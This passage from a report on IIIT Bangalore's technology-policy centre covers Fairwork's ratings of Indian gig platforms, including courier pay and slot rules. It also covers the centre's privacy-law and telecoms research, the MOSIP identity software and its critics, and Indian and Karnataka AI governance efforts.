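A zero means that Fairwork did not have enough evidence to award a point, not that the company was shown to treat workers badly. The report thanks seven companies for sharing evidence. The four it does not thank, Flipkart, Ola, Porter and Uber, have the lowest scores. Their workers may well have worse conditions, and a company with good policies has every reason to share them. But the scores partly measure willingness to cooperate, and the totals don't show how much.

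The interviews cannot settle the matter either because, as Fairwork explains, they reveal which problems exist but not how common they are. They are most useful for checking a company's claims, for example by asking a courier whether the insurance the company advertises has ever paid out.

These appear to be the latest Indian ratings. Fairwork set them to expire in October 2025, but CITAPP still featured them on its home page in July 2026. They are out of date in at least one respect, because BluSmart suspended its taxi service in April 2025. Fairwork's scores have also been low over the longer term, averaging three out of ten across almost 60 Indian ratings since 2019.

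### Pay after petrol

Only bigbasket and Urban Company earned the minimum-wage point in 2024, and no company earned the living-wage point. Flipkart had earned the minimum-wage point in 2023 but did not keep it.

The case of a 54-year-old Swiggy courier in Thiruvananthapuram, whom Fairwork calls Pradeep, shows how much costs can reduce a worker's pay. On an average day he earned 1,000 rupees from orders and bonuses, and had 650 left after buying fuel. For a 14-hour day, that is about 46 rupees an hour, below the local minimum of 67 rupees for delivery workers. Motorbike repairs would reduce it further. He said the price of petrol had nearly doubled in six years while Swiggy still paid 25 rupees an order.

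This is one man's estimate, and his 14 hours may include breaks, so it does not show what a typical Swiggy courier earns. Still, Swiggy scored six out of ten, the joint highest, without showing that its couriers earned the minimum wage. People who use the ratings to choose where to order food should probably check the pay score before the total. Swiggy told Fairwork that it would soon guarantee the hourly minimum after costs, which could affect around 400,000 workers.

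### Management by app

Platforms that manage workers by algorithm can block them abruptly. A courier in Chennai, whom Fairwork calls Venkat, bought a small truck to work for a delivery company. When he refused to carry a pipe that was too long for the truck, the customer cancelled and complained, and the app blocked his account within minutes. He contacted customer support to explain, but got stock replies, often hours late.

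The 2024 report concentrates on how companies control when people work. Platform workers in India used to log in whenever they liked, although bonuses already pushed them towards busy hours. In 2022 one company began making them book fixed slots in advance, and by 2024 many others had followed. Companies sort workers into tiers by performance, and the higher tiers get first choice of slots. The companies argue that the system makes deliveries more efficient and raises earnings, but Fairwork's interviews suggest that not all workers earn more.

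A food delivery courier in Thiruvananthapuram had to work 80 one-hour slots and deliver 95 orders in a week to earn a 4,000-rupee bonus, and had to be available at lunch and dinner. A beautician in Bengaluru committed to 220 hours a month. In Delhi, a taxi driver had until Saturday to cancel the slots he had booked. A family emergency came up that night, after the deadline, and he left for his village. The company fined him 450 rupees and took away his access to the best slots. He accepted the fine but did not understand why he should also lose the slots.

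A Delhi courier said his company required him to be online 70 hours a week and accept 85 per cent of orders. After he visited his village and fell short, the app began making him wait 10 to 20 seconds before he could accept each order. By then other couriers had taken it, which made it almost impossible to get back to 85 per cent.

The audits that Fairwork rewards might not catch this. BluSmart, Swiggy, Urban Company and Zomato earned their second management point partly for having outsiders regularly check their algorithms for bias. Such a check looks for groups of workers who do worse than others, so a bad rule could easily pass if it applies to everyone, as does a ten-second delay for every worker who misses the target.

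Reports from 2026 suggest that the problems have continued. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Why gig workers can’t choose working hours even in extreme weather*, reports that workers are losing the power to choose their hours. That flexibility had particularly attracted women who also run a household. A nationwide survey of 1,000 workers, covered in Business Standard's *Platform workers face high occupational risks, limited protection* (2026), found gaps in insurance and safety training. Two years earlier, seven of the 11 companies had earned Fairwork's point for safety equipment and training. The survey may have covered other companies, but the contrast is a reason to ask how many workers a written policy reaches.

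### What the companies changed, and what they resist

Several companies changed their policies after talking to Fairwork. BluSmart introduced free accident insurance. Swiggy promised to compensate couriers for income lost when its app fails, and bigbasket began blocking customers who discriminate against workers. Amazon adopted a rule against punishing workers who complain. Fairwork acknowledges that companies also respond to wider economic and social pressure, so it is hard to know which of these changes would have happened anyway. The fastest way for a company to raise its score is to rewrite documents, which costs less than raising pay.

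No Indian company has earned a point for representation since 2019, because none has shown that it is willing to recognise an independent body of workers. Zomato set up a channel for collective complaints, but its own managers run it. Urban Company's chief executive has said that the company prefers to deal with workers directly, and that local politicians and unions may be after "political mileage".

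The companies' best-documented objections are to regulation rather than to Fairwork's scoring. In 2024 the state of Karnataka published a draft law on platform work that Fairwork's team had helped shape. Two industry bodies opposed much of it. NASSCOM, which represents technology companies, argued that platforms do not control independent contractors, so a legal right to refuse jobs was redundant. It also objected to disclosing how ratings affect work allocation, saying this could expose trade secrets. The Internet and Mobile Association of India warned that a welfare fee could raise prices and leave workers with fewer jobs.

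Fairwork's team seems to have been too quick to dismiss the warning about jobs as speculation. A fee on each transaction could plausibly raise prices and reduce orders, though the association didn't estimate by how much. The team's argument about control is much stronger. The Delhi courier could refuse any order, but if he refused more than 15 in 100, the app would make him wait while others took the next one.

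Governments have since argued over the same questions internationally. Jaiman and Garg (2026) report in *ILO'S Convention For Platform Workers* that the International Labour Organization adopted its first convention on platform work on 12 June 2026 and that India abstained.

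## Policy arguments, identity software and training for officials

Fairwork helped shape Karnataka's draft law on platform work, the clearest case of the centre's research influencing legislation. Most of the centre's other attempts to influence policy are harder to trace because they went through books, courses and unnamed committees. The institute's biggest contribution to how governments work, the identity software MOSIP, comes from a different unit.

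### A social contract for privacy

Asilata Karandikar, a doctoral student of Sridhar's, studies how privacy law affects the relationship between citizens and the state. According to IIIT Bangalore, she belongs to both CITAPP and the institute's Web Science Lab. She examines privacy and consent as part of the social contract, which in political philosophy is the bargain by which people accept a government's power in return for protection. She and Sridhar presented a paper on the subject in Hyderabad in September 2025, and Mehta (2025) introduced it to a wider audience in *An Emergent Social Contract for a Digital World*.

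Their method, Institutional Grammar, breaks a law down sentence by sentence. For each rule, the researcher notes who it applies to, what they must, may or must not do, and under what conditions. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, for example, requires an organisation to tell people when their data leaks. The leak is an "activation condition" because the duty begins only when it happens. An "execution constraint", such as a deadline, limits how the organisation carries out the duty.

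Some sentences in a law create roles. The 2023 Act defines a "data fiduciary" as whoever decides why and how to process personal data. In Institutional Grammar, such definitions are constitutive clauses, while regulatory clauses tell people how to behave. The distinction is useful because a legislature can weaken a right through either kind. It can leave out a duty, which critics would probably notice, or define who owes it so narrowly that hardly anyone qualifies.

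Karandikar and Sridhar compared Indian and EU data protection laws in this way and interviewed litigators, corporate lawyers, law teachers and lawyers who work with civil society groups. According to the abstract that IIIT Bangalore published, the conditions and constraints that the laws attach to each role limit the right to privacy, and the lawyers disagreed about the resulting relationship between state and citizen.

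One such limit in the Indian Act lets the central government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as national security, so someone who read only the list of citizens' rights would overestimate the protection they have. But the method is less good at showing how much a clause matters. One exemption for state agencies could outweigh twenty duties on shopkeepers, and counting clauses would not show that.

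The interviews also have a gap, because all the interviewees were legal experts and a social contract is supposed to rest on what citizens would agree to. Sridhar's survey of people who borrow through apps might help to fill this gap. For now, researchers in India can study mainly the text of the law, since the Act does not take full effect until 13 May 2027, according to Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

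### Airwaves, algorithms and web design

Sridhar began writing for regulators long before this. CITAPP lists three books by him on telecoms and technology policy, from 2012, 2014 and 2019, and a collection he edited, *Data-Centric Living*.

*The Dynamics of Spectrum Management* (2014), which he wrote with the economist Rohit Prasad, is about who gets to use which radio frequencies. The two had earlier studied how many mobile operators India should have, at a time when some regions had about a dozen. More operators mean more competition, which should lower prices. But each operator then has less spectrum and needs more masts to carry the same number of calls, which raises costs. Past some point, an extra competitor could leave customers worse off. Letting companies share or trade frequencies eases the problem, because an operator with too few can get more without the government redistributing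 them all.

*Emerging ICT Policies and Regulations* (2019) moves from phone networks to the wider digital economy, where telecoms rules often fit badly. For instance, a WhatsApp call competes with an ordinary phone call, but only the phone company needs a telecoms licence. A regulator can lighten the rules for the phone company or extend them to the app, but either choice will draw objections.

*Data-Centric Living* covers biased algorithms, jobs lost to automation, addictive social media, digital identity and privacy law. Overall, it argues that regulation should curb the harm these technologies do while keeping the benefits. Few people would disagree, and this gives a regulator little help in deciding what to allow and what to restrict. Sridhar's simulation of an AI data market gave a more definite answer but relied on much stronger assumptions.

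Sanju Ahuja, who is in the department but not in CITAPP, studies dark patterns in web design rather than AI policy. IIIT Bangalore says her past research was about EU regulation and that she now wants to apply it to India.

Indian regulators have also taken an interest in dark patterns. Nadkarni reports that in June 2026 the consumer protection authority fined two companies, PhysicsWallah and McAfee's Indian business, over three of them. These were "basket sneaking" (adding an item to a customer's order without asking), "confirm shaming" (wording a refusal so that the customer feels guilty) and "forced action" (making people do something unrelated to get what they came for). The fines were very small. The insurance regulator has commissioned a nine-month study of dark patterns from the Institute of Public Auditors of India. Neither regulator is known to have used Ahuja's work.

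### Committees and courses

Sridhar has served on Indian government committees on telecoms and IT, and Prakash has served on national and regional groups that draw up policy on digital government and development. This is their own work rather than the centre's. CITAPP does not name any of these bodies, so readers cannot compare their recommendations with what either man had argued.

Chaudhuri's contact with the central government is better documented. In November 2022, while still at the centre, she joined a panel on governing platforms' algorithms. According to CITAPP's *Invited Panel Discussion* (2022), the organisers were a policy centre at IIT Bombay and NITI Aayog, the government think tank that had proposed the AI data marketplace. One of the centre's stated aims is to get research to governments before they choose a policy. Although a think tank's report is still some way from being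 law, the invitation came a little late for that aim because NITI Aayog had recently published its own report on gig work.

The centre offered a three-day course on AI and connected devices in March 2023. CITAPP's *Unpacking Emerging Technologies for Decision Makers* (2023) argues that managers and officials outside the IT industry increasingly rely on systems whose workings they cannot understand. Many buy a ready-made product from a large vendor, and an office that runs a complex public service may then have to reorganise abruptly to fit it. CITAPP wanted to teach them enough about the technology to start from their own needs.

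If a district health office keeps running out of vaccines, an official who has seen only a vendor's demonstration might buy an AI system to forecast demand. An official who knows that forecasts depend on past stock records might check those records first, and might find that sensors for the clinic fridges would be a better use of the money.

The course lasted three days, which is probably long enough to learn to ask a vendor difficult questions but not to audit the vendor's system. It also covered ethical concerns and how an organisation could address them. It cost 10,000 rupees for working professionals and 2,500 for students, and was open to lecturers, researchers and system designers as well as decision-makers. CITAPP has not published who attended, so the course may have reached few officials.

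Prakash has had more direct access to people in power through the United Nations training centre for which he also prepared material. According to CITAPP, he has taught senior officials and political representatives from countries in South and South-East Asia. Few academics have this kind of access, but it is hard to know how his teaching affected what the officials and politicians later did.

### Advice that a phone company took

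The best-documented adoption of advice from the centre's staff was by Samsung. Mudliar and four students, three of them taking the MSc in Digital Society, studied how people share mobile data through a phone's hotspot. CITAPP says they did the fieldwork between February and April 2023 under PRISM, a Samsung programme, and received a cash award of 86,400 rupees.

They recommended that phone owners be able to see and control how much data others use, and to block some users. These controls matter when data costs money and the person asking for it is a relative or a boss, because setting a limit on the phone is easier than refusing to share. CITAPP reports that Samsung redesigned its hotspot features in line with the findings, in every market where it sells phones. CITAPP's news list places the announcement between items from October 2023 and July 2024, so the change took about a year or less.

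CITAPP is reporting its own success here, and Samsung's designers may already have been considering some of these features. Still, the Samsung case has both a specific recommendation and a specific change, which none of the government committees has. It probably helped that Samsung had asked for the advice and could act on it without anyone else's agreement.

### How MOSIP works

Governments have adopted MOSIP far more widely than anything CITAPP has made. The known links between the two are S. Rajagopalan, who works for both, and MOSIP's grant for the centre's ration research.

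The institute started MOSIP in 2018 with money from the Gates Foundation, Tata Trusts and the Omidyar Network. Aadhaar had attracted interest abroad, but it is India's own working system, so MOSIP's engineers wrote new, openly licensed software. A government that adopts it pays no licence fee but still has to pay for computers, fingerprint readers and staff, and usually for a contractor to put the system together. MOSIP is a project of the institute, not a company, and the institute's governing body decides on the appointment of MOSIP's head.

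A person enrols by visiting an operator, who records details such as name and date of birth and takes fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. Each government chooses which of these to collect. The software encrypts the record and sends it to a central system, which looks for signs that the person has enrolled before, a step called deduplication. If the system finds a likely match, an official can examine the two records. Otherwise, the system issues an identity number.

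Deduplication is hard because the system has to compare each new person with everyone already enrolled. A country of 50 million people needs about 1.25 million billion comparisons (50 million squared, divided by two). If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in a billion comparisons, it would raise about 1.25 million false alarms. MOSIP does not include the matching software. Governments normally buy it from a specialist company, so an open-source identity system can still depend on a commercial product for its most difficult task.

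In authentication, the everyday check, someone gives a bank or welfare office their number along with a fingerprint, face scan or one-time code, and the system compares it with that one person's record. The system returns a yes or no, or shares some personal details if the person agrees. Mistakes typically turn away the right person, as happened to many people in Ajmer's ration queues. MOSIP allows several ways of proving identity, but Ajmer also officially offered a one-time code, and dealers refused to use it.

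Morocco was the first country to adopt MOSIP, for a population register that helps the government decide who should get social assistance. The largest user is probably the Philippines, where more than 80 million people had registered for the national identity system by 2024. Ethiopia's national identity programme also uses MOSIP. Other countries have piloted the software, so the number of countries using it is a poor measure of how many people rely on it.

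### The case against exporting it

Human rights researchers, including a group at New York University, have objected to the spread of identity systems modelled on Aadhaar. They worry that such systems make transactions easier without strengthening people's legal status, and that governments then require an identity number for essential services. A country can install the software in months, but may need years to set up an independent data protection authority or courts that an excluded person can afford to use.

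MOSIP replies that it supplies tools and each government decides how to use them. The government keeps the data, chooses which biometrics to collect and can replace parts of the system. Anyone can also inspect the code, which most commercial suppliers don't allow.

This is a good answer to the fear that a foreign supplier will control a country's identity system. It is a weaker answer to concerns about exclusion, because the critics' complaint is that governments will make bad decisions. An outsider could not have learned from open code that dealers in Rajasthan were refusing to use one-time codes. MOSIP could address more of the complaint by helping governments publish the "metrics of exclusion" that Breckenridge called for.

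### The two other infrastructure centres

Two other units at the institute work in this field. Pramod Varma, the chief architect of Aadhaar, helped found the Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure in 2023. It advises governments on planning identity, payment and data-sharing systems. The Centre for Open Societal Systems focuses on openly licensed technology for social purposes.

CITAPP does not appear to have a formal role in MOSIP or the Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure. Its staff profiles mention no posts at either, although Prakash's lists the accessibility and electronic health centres he helped set up. The profiles are not conclusive, since Rajagopalan's leaves out his position at MOSIP. The approaches also differ, as the Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure helps governments build such systems, while CITAPP's 2025 workshop invited critical research on them.

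### AI rules in Delhi and Bengaluru

The Indian government published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, drafted them. The guidelines make recommendations on six subjects: infrastructure, training, regulation, risk reduction, accountability and institutions. They give strategic oversight to an AI Governance Group, supported by a committee of technology and policy experts, and leave technical testing and safety research to an AI Safety Institute.

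According to the government's Press Information Bureau, the framework rests on seven principles and takes a "techno-legal" approach. This means building legal requirements into the technology, for example by designing a database that releases a record only if the person has consented. Such a design would still not protect the people in a borrower's contact list.

There is no available evidence that CITAPP or its staff contributed to the guidelines. They may have commented on the draft, which the government opened for public comment in January 2025.

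The government had said it was not considering a separate AI law, but in April 2026 Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that a newly formed official group would push for a single legal framework covering AI companies, including those that make chatbots. In June the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India needed a new law for AI because the existing IT Act dates from 2000. That month the central bank also published draft guidance on the risks of the models lenders use, including AI systems bought from other companies. The guidance could eventually affect the kind of loan apps the centre has studied.

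On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, with safety and deepfakes among its main subjects, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). In early December the ministry blamed the paper's delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). A consultation would give CITAPP's staff a clear opportunity to submit evidence.

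Karnataka, the centre's home state, set up its own committee on responsible AI in March 2026. Its job is to write a framework for using AI across the state's government and public services, according to Rediff's *Karnataka Establishes Committee to Guide Ethical AI Use in Government* (2026). Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, chairs the committee, which had 60 days to produce an interim report and 90 days to make its final recommendations.

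CIO Insider's *Karnataka Forms AI Panel Led by Kris Gopalakrishnan* (2026) describes a framework meant to sort AI systems by risk and identify practices to restrict or ban, including social scoring, excessive surveillance and important automated decisions that no human oversees. The framework is also meant to protect people when the state uses AI in welfare, health, education, policing or financial decisions, and to give them a way to complain.

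The centre has unusually good evidence on human oversight from the ration dealers in Ajmer who could not overrule the machine. A rule requiring a human to be present might achieve very little unless it also gave that person the power to overrule the machine and hand over the wheat.

It is unclear whether the committee has heard this evidence. Debabrata Das, the institute's director, is a member, but that does not make the committee's work CITAPP's. Deccan Herald's *Surveillance, social scoring discussed in Karnataka's first AI panel meeting* puts the membership at 13. The people CIO Insider lists and the official who acts as secretary account for all 13, and none is on CITAPP's staff. Most come from technology companies, including IBM, Accenture and Wipro. NASSCOM, which opposed much of the state's draft law on platform work, has a seat, but no organisation of welfare recipients or platform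 workers does.
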